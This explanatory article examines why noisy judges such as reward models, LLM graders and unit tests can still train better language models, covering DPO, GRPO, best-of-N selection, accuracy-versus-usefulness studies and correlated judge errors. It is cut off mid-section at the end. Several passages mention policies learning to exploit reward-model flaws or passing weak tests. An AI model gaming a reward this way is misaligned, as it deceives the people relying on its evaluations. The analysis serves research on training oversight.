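# Why a weak judge can still be a useful training signal

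## How a judge's verdicts become training data

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and then to imitate example answers to instructions. After that, it produces its own answers, a judge scores or compares them, and training makes the better-rated kind of answer more likely. The judge may be a person, a language model with grading instructions, or a reward model, a network that outputs a single number for the quality of an answer. Researchers call the model being trained the policy.

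Policies trained on a judge's verdicts tend to improve even though the judge is often wrong. UltraFeedback, a public dataset used to train many open models, is a well-documented case. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected about 64,000 prompts, took answers to each from four models out of a pool of 17, and had GPT-4 score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They also asked three students to compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with a single student 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. A reward model trained only on GPT-4's scores picked the answer that people preferred in 66.8% of pairs from four other datasets, where guessing would give 50%. Adding other public data to its training raised this to 71.0%.

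Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) compared five preference datasets in *When Data Is the Algorithm* and cited these ranges (59 to 68% agreement, 66 to 71% accuracy) as a sign of noise in the labels. A second reward model they ran disagreed with the labels on 20 to 30% of the pairs in UltraFeedback and three of the other datasets. That model was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so one would expect it to agree with the labels more often than an independent model would. Yet training on UltraFeedback raised the average score across 14 benchmarks from 50.09 to 51.39 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and from 56.55 to 58.39 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Most of these benchmarks have answer keys or automatic tests, so the gains don't only reflect GPT-4's preferences. The gains were uneven, though, and the Llama model rose from 12.08 to 18.81 on competition mathematics but slipped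 from 72.45 to 71.59 on following instructions.

Many of the disputed labels involve answers of about equal quality, so disagreement does not always mean error. Any two of the three students agreed only 55 to 58% of the time, and GPT-4 often gave two answers the same score, which made the choice of the "better" one arbitrary. Even so, a large share of the data carries either no information or the wrong information.

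### Labelling preference pairs

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, with a label that marks one answer as chosen and the other as rejected. Any model can easily write the two answers. The label is harder to obtain, and the judge supplies it.

One way to use the pairs is to train a reward model on them. This usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards. The probability is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so an answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance of winning. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. It can then score answers that no person has seen.

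Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the standard goal of preference training, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from the original model. For any reward function, the best policy under that goal has a known form, and they solved it backwards for the reward. The result is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the original model did, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. This last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Putting the remainder into the Bradley–Terry model gives the DPO loss, the quantity that training makes as small as it can:

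$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, produces answer $y$ to prompt $x$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has made answer $y$ more or less probable. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training ties the policy to the reference model, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

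Suppose the prompt asks for 17 × 6. The reference model gives the answer "102" with probability 0.20 and "112" with probability 0.30, the judge chooses "102", and $\beta$ is 0.5. At the start the policy equals the reference, so both ratios are 1, the logarithm of their quotient is zero, and the loss is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. If training raises the probability of "102" to 0.30 and lowers that of "112" to 0.20, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.405, $\sigma$ becomes 0.6, and the loss falls to 0.511. The formula uses the judge's label, not the correct answer, so if the judge had wrongly chosen "112", the first update would have had the same size and the opposite direction.

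### Rewarding answers during reinforcement learning

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. In reinforcement learning the judge scores new answers as the policy produces them, so its verdicts follow the policy as it changes. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, is a common method of this kind. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps:

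1. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt.
2. The judge gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the rest of the group.
4. An update makes answers with above-average rewards more probable and the others less so.

The third step produces the advantage, the number that decides how hard the update pushes on each answer:

$$\hat{A}_{i,t} = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\operatorname{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

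In this formula, $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$, $\mathbf{r}$ is the list of all $G$ rewards in the group, and mean and std are its average and standard deviation. The index $t$ runs over the answer's tokens, the word fragments from which a model builds text. In the basic version, every token of an answer receives the same advantage.

Suppose a judge scores four answers to 17 × 6, giving 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and only "102" is correct. If the judge accepts only "102", the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so "102" gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer gets −0.58. If the judge also accepts "112", both accepted answers get +1 and both rejected answers get −1. Training still reinforces "102", but less strongly, and it reinforces "112" equally.

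If a judge scores every answer too high by the same amount, subtracting the group's average reward removes the error. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise describes the advantage as the value of an answer relative to others from the same prompt. So if all answers in a group receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from that group. Larger groups make such ties less likely, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. Its judge was a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter base, the same size as the policy. Training raised the policy's score on the MATH benchmark of competition problems from 46.8% to 51.7%.

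For mathematics and code, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the final answer or runs the code against tests. These programs can still make errors. Rad and colleagues point out that unit tests cover only some of the cases the code must handle, so faulty code can pass, and that a checker can fail to recognise a correct solution. Human labels also contain mistakes, and language models that act as judges can have systematic biases.

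### Picking the best of several answers

The simplest way to use a judge is best-of-$N$ selection, which doesn't train the policy. The policy writes $N$ answers, the judge scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same title as the textbook, describes this as using the reward model to rerank answers instead of as a training objective.

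A judge is useful to the extent that it can rank the answers to a single prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers, the best of which has a true quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four the same top score, the choice between them is random and the expected quality drops to about 0.74. The same judge can look good over a whole dataset just by giving higher scores on easier prompts.

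UltraFeedback's reward model did much better than chance at this. When Cui and colleagues used it to choose among answers from a 13-billion-parameter model, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI system rose from 76.5% with one answer to 84.6% with two and 91.5% with sixteen. However, GPT-4 decided which answers won and had also supplied much of the reward model's training data, so the test somewhat favours the reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also warns that having more candidates makes it easier to find an answer that scores well only because of a flaw in the reward model.

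### Two meanings of "weak"

A judge can be weak because it errs often or because it is less capable at the task than the policy it trains, and either can be true without the other. Cui and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model with scores from GPT-4, which was more capable than that model but still disagreed with people on a large share of pairs. A good set of unit tests cannot write code, but it may separate working programs from broken ones with almost no errors.

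In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) studied judges that are less capable than the policy. They trained a language model with only 125 million parameters on part of a human-labelled dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, had it label the remaining pairs, and used those labels to train a policy with 1.3 billion parameters. They did the same with a judge of 0.5 billion parameters and a policy of 7 billion. Averaged over the two, policies trained on the small judges' labels did better than policies trained on human labels on the harmlessness pairs and on the combined data, but not on the helpfulness pairs alone. They ran each experiment once and measured success by how often another reward model rated the trained policy's answer above that of its starting point. The small judges had also learned from human labels, so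 the experiment does not show that a judge can be trained without them.

A judge's lower capability matters most when the model it supervises is more capable. Cui and colleagues note that human feedback is hard to apply to superhuman tasks because it depends on what humans can assess. A person grading a proof or a large program that they could not have written is a weak judge in this sense, however careful they are, and there may be no better judge available. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to have models help supervise other models, but the supervising models may have the same limitation.

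### Evaluating one answer and training on many

A judge's accuracy is the share of its verdicts that match the true label on a stated set of examples. Its training usefulness is the true quality of the policy trained on those verdicts. An evaluator has to judge the answer at hand correctly. In best-of-$N$ selection, for example, the user receives only one answer, so later verdicts can't make up for a bad choice.

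In the DPO runs of Djuhera and colleagues, each update combined the verdicts on 128 pairs, and at one pair per prompt a single pass through UltraFeedback takes roughly 500 updates. If their second reward model was right about the disputed pairs, some 26 to 38 pairs in a typical batch pushed the policy the wrong way, and the other 90 to 102 pushed it the right way. The policy moves according to the sum of these pushes, so a trainer only needs many updates together to move it towards better answers. Whether they do depends on whether the judge's errors are independent or repeat themselves, and on whether the policy learns to exploit them.

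## How well a judge's accuracy predicts the model trained on it

Developers usually choose a judge by its accuracy, because testing it on a few thousand labelled examples is quick and training a policy on its verdicts can take days. They expect the more accurate judge to train the better policy. Studies that tested this expectation reached different conclusions, partly because a judge's accuracy depends on the examples used to measure it.

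### Defining accuracy and usefulness

In symbols, the accuracy of a judge $J$ on a set of answer pairs $D$ is:

$$\operatorname{Acc}_D(J) = \Pr_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\left[\,J \text{ prefers } y_w \text{ to } y_l\,\right]$$

Here $y_w$ is the better answer according to the true label, regardless of which one the judge chose. A reward model prefers the answer it scores higher.

Training usefulness is an average of true quality $q$ over the trained policy's answers:

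$$U(J) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_J(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\,q(x,y)\,\right]$$

The trained policy $\pi_J$ depends not only on the judge but also on the starting model, the prompts, the training method and the number of updates, so a fair comparison holds all of these fixed and changes only the judge. To compare results across different standards of quality, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, used the share of the attainable gain:

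$$\frac{U(J)-U_0}{U^{*}-U_0}$$

$U_0$ is the quality of the policy before training, and $U^{*}$ is its quality after the same training with a perfect judge. A judge scores 0 if training on its verdicts leaves the policy's quality unchanged, 1 if it improves the policy as much as training with a perfect judge would, and less than 0 if it makes the policy worse.

The set $D$ appears only in the definition of accuracy. It is fixed before training starts, and the answers the policy writes during training may look quite different from those in $D$.

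### Accuracy on which examples?

Suppose a judge of arithmetic checks only the last digit. Given 17 × 6, it will always prefer "102" to "105" or "97", so its accuracy is 100% on a benchmark of such pairs. But if the policy's usual mistake is "112", the judge can only guess between the policy's right and wrong answers, and its accuracy is 50% on the pairs that matter for training.

Real judges show gaps as large as this. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open models on LLMBar, an instruction-following benchmark with an easy part and an adversarial part, in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The median judge agreed with the human label on 89% of the easy pairs. On the adversarial pairs, average agreement was 45.6%, even with each pair shown in both orders to cancel any position preference, and almost three quarters of the judges scored below chance.

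Accuracy carries over better when the new examples resemble the old ones. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 931 recordings of AI agents attempting tasks on Android phones, taken from six existing benchmarks, and had people label each attempt as a success or a failure. Of 30 judges, the one most accurate on five of the benchmarks ranked between first and ninth on the sixth, depending on which benchmark was held out, and was on average 2.2 percentage points behind the best. A judge that other researchers had trained on recordings of web browsing did much worse, with 76.3% accuracy on the phone tasks, below all 30.

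Judging an example sometimes requires information that the judge doesn't have. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs in which both answers are good by general standards but only one suits the particular user. The best model reached 75.94% accuracy in its strongest subject area. By default, though, the judges saw nothing about the user, so they had to rely on preferences the user shared with other people. Ma and colleagues also report that accuracy on their pairs predicts the results of best-of-$N$ selection and reinforcement learning better than accuracy on earlier benchmarks of personal preference does. They graded those results by the same kind of personal criteria they used to build the pairs, which makes a close match more likely.

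### Studies that found a loose link

Measuring this link requires many judges, a policy trained on each, and a standard of true quality. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, each on preference data with a different share of the labels flipped. They used one reward model as the standard and the other nine as judges of varying accuracy. Repeating this with each model as the standard gave 90 combinations of a judge and a standard. They optimized the policy, also the 8-billion-parameter Llama, against each judge using both best-of-$N$ selection and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning method from which GRPO descends.

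More accurate judges tended to give better policies. The rank correlation between a judge's accuracy and its policy's result was 0.753 for best-of-$N$ and 0.610 for PPO, where 1 means the two orders match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak because judges of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. They also ranked the policies and averaged the reciprocal of the rank of the one trained on the most accurate judge. Under PPO this average was 0.517, close to the 0.5 it would be if that policy always came second and well below the 1 it would be if it always came first.

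The choice of test examples changed these figures. When Wen and colleagues replaced the original test pairs, which came from a mixture of models, with answers from the policy's own starting model, the correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.610 to 0.648, and fell for best-of-$N$, from 0.753 to 0.644. So testing a judge on the policy's own answers doesn't always give a better forecast. Their setting may understate the benefit, however, because all ten judges were versions of the same model and probably shared most of their blind spots, and because a policy's answers change during training.

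The quality of the test answers mattered more. Best-of-$N$ results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of middling and poor answers, while PPO results correlated best with accuracy on pairs of very good and middling answers. PPO changes the policy more, so the judge has to compare better answers than the starting model usually gives, and its skill at spotting bad ones becomes less relevant.

The subject of the prompts mattered too, but only for best-of-$N$. When the policy answered mathematics prompts, the result had a correlation of 0.610 with the judge's accuracy on mathematics pairs and 0.244 with its accuracy on programming pairs. Under PPO, accuracy on mathematics pairs was the worst of five predictors of mathematics results, at 0.145. Wen and colleagues suggest that training on one kind of prompt affects the others. Testing the judge on five answers per prompt instead of two improved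 the prediction a little in both settings. Calibration, the match between a judge's confidence and how often it is right, was almost no use as a predictor.

Some of this looseness would vanish if judges made only random errors. In the simplest case that Wen and colleagues analyse, a judge's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Accuracy and usefulness in best-of-$N$ selection then both depend on a single number, the correlation $c$ between the judge's scores and true quality:

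$$\operatorname{Acc} = 1 - \frac{\arccos c}{180^\circ}, \qquad \frac{U(J)-U_0}{U^{*}-U_0} = c$$

By this calculation, for any $N$, a judge that is right about 60% of pairs captures 31% of the gain from a perfect judge, rising to 71% at 75% accuracy and 95% at 90%. A mediocre judge can therefore be quite useful, and two judges of equal accuracy are equally useful.

Independent noise does not explain all the measurements. When the reward model trained on unflipped labels defined true quality, true quality hardly fell as selection by the other judges became stricter. When the model trained on 15% flipped labels defined it, stricter selection eventually lowered true quality for nearly every judge. Some judges with similar accuracy differed in this way. Independent noise makes selection less effective, but it can't make stricter selection worse than looser selection, so the judges whose stricter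 selection lowered true quality must also have made another kind of error.

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that language models trained to answer questions did better with moderately accurate reward models than with highly accurate ones. The study used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness, all built on Longformer, a language model for long documents. One possible reason for the result is that the most accurate reward models gave good and bad answers scores that were too close together for the language model to learn from. The result comes from small, specialised reward models on one dataset, and later experiments with language models as judges have mostly found that more accuracy helps.

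### Studies in which better judges trained better policies

Wang, Gu and colleagues also used their judges for training. They used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that operates a phone by looking at its screen. The training tasks were the easier ones in AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The model made eight attempts at each task, and each attempt earned a reward of 1 or 0. In one run, the reward came from AndroidWorld's own scripts, which inspect the state of the phone. In three others, it came from a judge, a language model that looked at up to 48 screenshots of the attempt. AndroidWorld's scripts then graded all four trained models.

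In the table, accuracy, precision and recall are measured against human labels on 205 AndroidWorld attempts by other agents. Precision is the share of accepted attempts that had succeeded, and recall is the share of successful attempts that the judge accepted. The last three columns give the trained policy's success rate. All figures are percentages.

| Reward source | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Easy tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, best checkpoint | All tasks, final checkpoint |
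|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 94.6 | 98.6 | 87.2 | 54.6 | 36.8 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2 | 86.9 | 93.6 | 45.4 | 30.2 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 93.7 | 75.6 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 25.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8 | 80.2 | 93.6 | 39.9 | 26.4 | 25.9 |

The success rates follow the order of the judges' accuracies, but there are only four policies, and with two judges tied, this order would come up by chance one time in twelve. The scripts also had an unfair advantage. They disagree with people on 5.4% of attempts, but they graded the final policies too, so their training signal matched the grader exactly. Wang, Gu and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound. Without the scripts, only the three language models are left to compare, and the accuracy gap of 3.4 percentage points between GPT-5-mini and the other two is seven of the 205 attempts. The reported computing time also corresponds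 to one training run per reward source, so the averages over three random seeds reflect variation in testing, not in training.

GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, each misjudging 23 of the 205 attempts, but they made different errors. The percentages in the table imply that GPT-5.2 rejected 19 successes and accepted 4 failures, while Qwen rejected 5 successes and accepted 18 failures. The policy trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better at its best checkpoint, which would make sense if rewarding failures does more harm than overlooking successes. But the two policies tied on the full set of tasks at the final checkpoint, so this is weak evidence. Across the 30 judges, precision had a correlation of 0.00 with how well a judge reproduced the human ranking of 24 agents, compared with 0.89 for accuracy. The best judge for ranking agents may therefore not be the best one for training.

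*InfiMed-ORBIT* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) compared judges that differ much more in ability. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, learned to answer patients' questions in about 2,000 medical conversations. Another model wrote an average of twelve criteria for each conversation, using criteria by medical experts as examples. Each criterion carried points, positive for things a good answer should do and negative for harmful mistakes. The judge decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the sum of their points. The researchers varied only the judge. They graded every policy with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult medical conversations.

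They also used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on individual criteria. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Judge during training | Agreement with GPT-4.1 (kappa) | Training steps | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 0 | 7.22 |
| Qwen3-4B, the policy's own starting model | 0.235 | 200 | 13.64 |
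| Qwen3-8B | 0.465 | 200 | 14.56 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.415 | 200 | 17.89 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.585 | 140 | 17.20 |

Among the Qwen judges, larger ones trained better policies. But the smallest judge still produced 60% of the improvement that the 30-billion-parameter judge did, even though it agreed poorly with GPT-4.1 and was no more capable than the policy, since it was the same model. The list of criteria surely helped it, because checking whether an answer tells the patient to see a doctor is easier than deciding how good the answer is overall.

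Those criteria affected the result more than the size of the judge did. When a single model wrote them without any expert examples, the score after training fell by 7.2 points, from 17.89 to 10.69. Replacing the 30-billion-parameter judge with the 4-billion-parameter one lowered the score by 4.25 points.

A judge's agreement with GPT-4.1 did not exactly predict how well the policy trained on it performed. The 8-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often than the 30-billion-parameter judge did, but trained a clearly worse policy. For the three Qwen judges, the order of the training results did match how closely each judge's ranking of whole answers across 200 conversations correlated with GPT-4.1's. From smallest judge to largest, the rank correlations were 0.391, 0.650 and 0.696. GPT-OSS-20B had the highest correlation, 0.806, but the policy trained on it scored lower.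 Its training run was shorter, so that score is only weak evidence against the pattern.

Mukherjee and Sitaram changed the labels while keeping the same judge. They trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the judge's internal activations to predict which answer people prefer. On the adversarial part of LLMBar, probes reached an average accuracy of up to 84.6%, compared with 45.6% for the judges' own verdicts. The judges' activations therefore contained information about quality that was missing from their verdicts. They then labelled the same preference pairs three ways, using a judge's verdicts, a probe's predictions and the human labels, and trained a small policy on each version with DPO.

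On adversarial LLMBar, only 53% of the verdict labels were right. A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on them agreed with the human label on 37 of 80 held-out pairs. It agreed on 63 when trained on the probe's labels and on 66 when trained on human labels, so the probe's labels recovered about 90% of the difference between training on verdict labels and training on human labels. A 3-billion-parameter policy agreed on 50 pairs when trained on verdict labels, 62 with the probe's labels and 69 with human labels.

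On RewardBench 2, a more general benchmark, there was much less room for improvement. Policies trained on verdicts agreed with 91 to 94% of the human labels, those trained on probe labels with 93 to 95%, and those trained on human labels with 96%. In a repeat of one of the three comparisons, the difference between training on verdicts and on probe labels disappeared.

These scores measure which of two given answers the policy favours, not how good its own answers are. Length could also explain much of them. On adversarial LLMBar, always choosing the shorter answer is right about 80% of the time, roughly matching the policies trained on probe labels. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and other surface features, and the probes still reached 68.6%, but we can't tell from the DPO results alone whether the policies learned more than a preference for short answers. The probes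 also needed human labels for training, so this method improves a judge's labels but does not replace people.

### Why the results differ

The two groups of studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Besides the rank correlation, Wen and colleagues report Kendall's tau, which compares judges two at a time. Its values imply that the more accurate of two judges gave the better policy about 83% of the time with best-of-$N$ and 73% of the time with PPO. A rule that holds in three cases out of four is useful, but it will often fail for a particular choice between two judges. In an experiment with only three or four judges, it will also often rank them all correctly.

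A judge's accuracy best predicts the model trained on it when the judges being compared differ widely in accuracy. The clearest effect in these studies was on adversarial LLMBar, where label accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%. In the medical study, the weakest judge by every measure also trained the weakest policy, but of the two judges with similar kappa values, the one with the lower kappa trained the better policy. The three language models in the phone study differ so little that a second training run could change their order. A developer can rely on accuracy to choose between judges that score 60% and 85% on suitable examples, but much less to choose between judges that score 89% and 92%.

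It also matters whether the judges make the same kinds of error. Models from one family that differ mainly in size probably share many habits, so the larger one is likely to make fewer of the same mistakes. Judges from different developers may fail in opposite ways at the same accuracy, as GPT-5.2 and Qwen did on the phone tasks. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the ten reward models of Wen and colleagues were as alike as separately trained judges can be, and accuracy still left much of the variation in the policies trained on them unexplained. Wen and colleagues ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, so the policies could drift far from the answers on which the judges had been tested.

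Finally, each study measured true quality differently. Wen and colleagues used the same reward model to measure both the judge's accuracy and the policy's quality. That should favour a close link between the two more than any other setup, yet the link was still loose. In the medical study, Wang, Liu and colleagues used a language model as the grader. It agreed with a physician on 79.6% of the criteria in 60 conversations, chosen because judges disagreed about them. The grader also belongs to the same model family as GPT-OSS-20B, one of the judges, so if the two share a weakness, the grader would overrate a policy that learned to exploit it. The results for the Qwen judges are more convincing on this point because those models come from another developer.

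People can grade the policies instead, at a higher cost. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick et al., 2025) trained policies on several reward models and had visitors to a public website vote on the answers, to find which benchmark scores predict what people will prefer. Human graders don't share the flaws the judge has as a language model, but they have biases of their own, and a judge trained on human preferences may have learned the same ones.

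## Why independent errors average out and repeated errors do not

Take a judge that picks the better answer of a pair with probability $q$, and whose errors on different pairs are independent. Count each correct verdict as +1 and each wrong one as −1. The expected value of a verdict, its signal, is then

$$q\cdot(+1)+(1-q)\cdot(-1)=2q-1$$

A judge with $q=0.6$ has a signal of 0.2. It is wrong about 40% of pairs, so any single verdict is weak evidence. The average over $n$ pairs is much better evidence, because its standard error, the typical distance between the observed average and 0.2, shrinks as $n$ grows:

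$$\text{standard error}=\sqrt{\frac{1-(2q-1)^2}{n}}$$

Over 1,000 pairs this comes to 0.03, less than a sixth of the signal. About 600 of the verdicts will be right, and the number will lie between 570 and 630 19 times out of 20.

Setting the signal equal to two standard errors gives the number of pairs a judge needs before its average verdict can be distinguished from chance. A judge that is right 75% of the time needs 12 pairs, one at 60% needs 96, one at 55% needs 396, and one at 51% needs about 10,000. For judges close to chance, the number grows as $1/(2q-1)^2$, so halving the signal quadruples the number of pairs needed, and at $q=0.5$ no number is enough.

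Reward models can still learn from training labels that are partly random. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced a share of the labels with random ones and tested the reward models trained on them on clean pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7% with half and 72.2% with three quarters. It fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, only when every label was random. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) also found that flipping labels at random did not change reward models' accuracy until the share of flipped labels passed a threshold.

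### Many votes on one pair, or one vote on many pairs

A developer can average verdicts either by collecting many verdicts on the same pair and taking the majority, or by collecting one verdict on each of many pairs and leaving the averaging to training.

The mathematics of majorities goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. If every voter is right with the same probability $p$ above one half, and the votes are independent, then the majority becomes more reliable as voters join, and its accuracy approaches 100%. For $2N+1$ voters, the chance that the majority is right is

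$$\sum_{i=0}^{N}\binom{2N+1}{i}\,p^{\,2N+1-i}(1-p)^{i}$$

where $i$ counts the wrong votes. With $p=0.6$, three votes give a majority that is right 65% of the time, eleven votes give 75%, and 101 votes give 98%.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) proves a version of the theorem in which the bound on the error probability shrinks exponentially, and each independent vote that is right with probability $p$ adds at least $(2p-1)^2/2$ to the exponent. Because $2p-1$ is squared, a judge that is wrong 70% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time, as long as the developer learns this from some labelled examples and reverses its votes.

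When each pair gets only one verdict, the labels never become more accurate, but training can still average out the errors if the pairs have something in common. For example, if the better answer in each of 1,000 pairs is the one that checks its arithmetic, a judge with 60% accuracy will prefer that answer in about 600 of them, so on balance training on its labels favors checking. But if one label favors an answer with the wrong birth year for an obscure poet, correct labels on other questions won't fix that error.

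### When a second label beats a new example

In *Get Another Label?* (2008), Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis asked whether a fixed labelling budget is better spent labelling new examples or relabelling old ones. They hid the true labels of 12 datasets and simulated labellers who gave the correct label with probability $p$. They trained decision trees on these noisy labels and tested the trees against true labels.

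Whether it was better to relabel old examples or label new ones depended on how bad the labels were and how many examples there already were. On a dataset about mushrooms, with $p=0.6$ and 100 examples, relabelling the same examples raised accuracy faster than labelling new ones, even when the new examples were free. With $p=0.8$ and only 50 examples, labelling new ones was better, because repeated votes soon made the 50 labels nearly perfect and more votes could add little.

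Relabelling looks better when examples are expensive. When a new example cost three times as much as a label and $p$ was 0.6, buying five labels per example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Average accuracy was also higher when the extra labels went to examples where both the existing votes and the trained model were uncertain (79.5%) than when they were spread evenly across all examples (73.7%).

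A language model can easily write new preference pairs, so it is better to judge new pairs than to judge the same ones again, unless the judge's accuracy is close to chance. Sheng and colleagues generated each label's error independently, but they warned that real labellers would make correlated errors. If a language model judges a pair wrongly, it will often make the same mistake when it judges that pair again.

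### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Suppose the errors of any two judges in a panel have correlation $r$, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means the judges always err together. If a single judge's error has variance $s^2$, the average error of $n$ judges has variance $\frac{s^2}{n}\left[1+(n-1)r\right]$. A panel of independent judges would have the same variance if its size were

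$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With $r=0.2$, ten judges are equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to 4.8. As $n$ grows, $n_{\text{eff}}$ approaches $1/r$, so adding more of these judges can never give the equivalent of more than five independent ones.

The formula also applies to one judge's verdicts on many pairs. If a quirk of the judge makes its errors on 1,000 pairs correlate at just 0.01, those verdicts give as much information as 91 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.03 to 0.10.

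Measured error correlations between language models are well above 0.01. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the verdicts of nine models from seven developers with the majority view of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. A larger panel with the same correlation would be equivalent to at most about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

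On preference pairs, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared small open models with frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google. These are their results on 400 pairs from RewardBench:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
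| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All eleven | 11 | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The frontier models made fewer errors but shared more of them, even across developers. Adding the small models doubled the number of effective votes, yet the three-model panel's majority vote was still the most accurate. The number of effective votes measures only how independent the votes are, so a developer also has to consider how accurate they are.

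Wrong reference labels may explain part of the high correlation among the best judges. When a reference label is wrong, every judge that gets the pair right is marked wrong, so these judges appear to err together. If 3% of the reference labels were wrong and each judge truly erred on 5% of pairs, independently of the others, the measured correlation would still be 0.33. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels as a check and found little change, but they tested the small models, whose many real errors make the effect harder to see.

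Hard questions can also make judges' errors correlate. If two judges guess on the same difficult items, their errors will coincide more often than chance would predict, but the guesses don't push training in any particular direction. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed and found that it explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. Multiple-choice questions give clearer evidence, because guessing cannot make models prefer the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice would give 33%. On a benchmark of Colombian law (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong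 option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

A panel can be less accurate than its best member even when errors are independent. Sheng and colleagues calculate that when three independent labellers are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time. Part of the loss on Colombian law may therefore come from weaker models outvoting the best one.

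Choosing judges from different developers helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the rate at which both do so is

$$p_1p_2+r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

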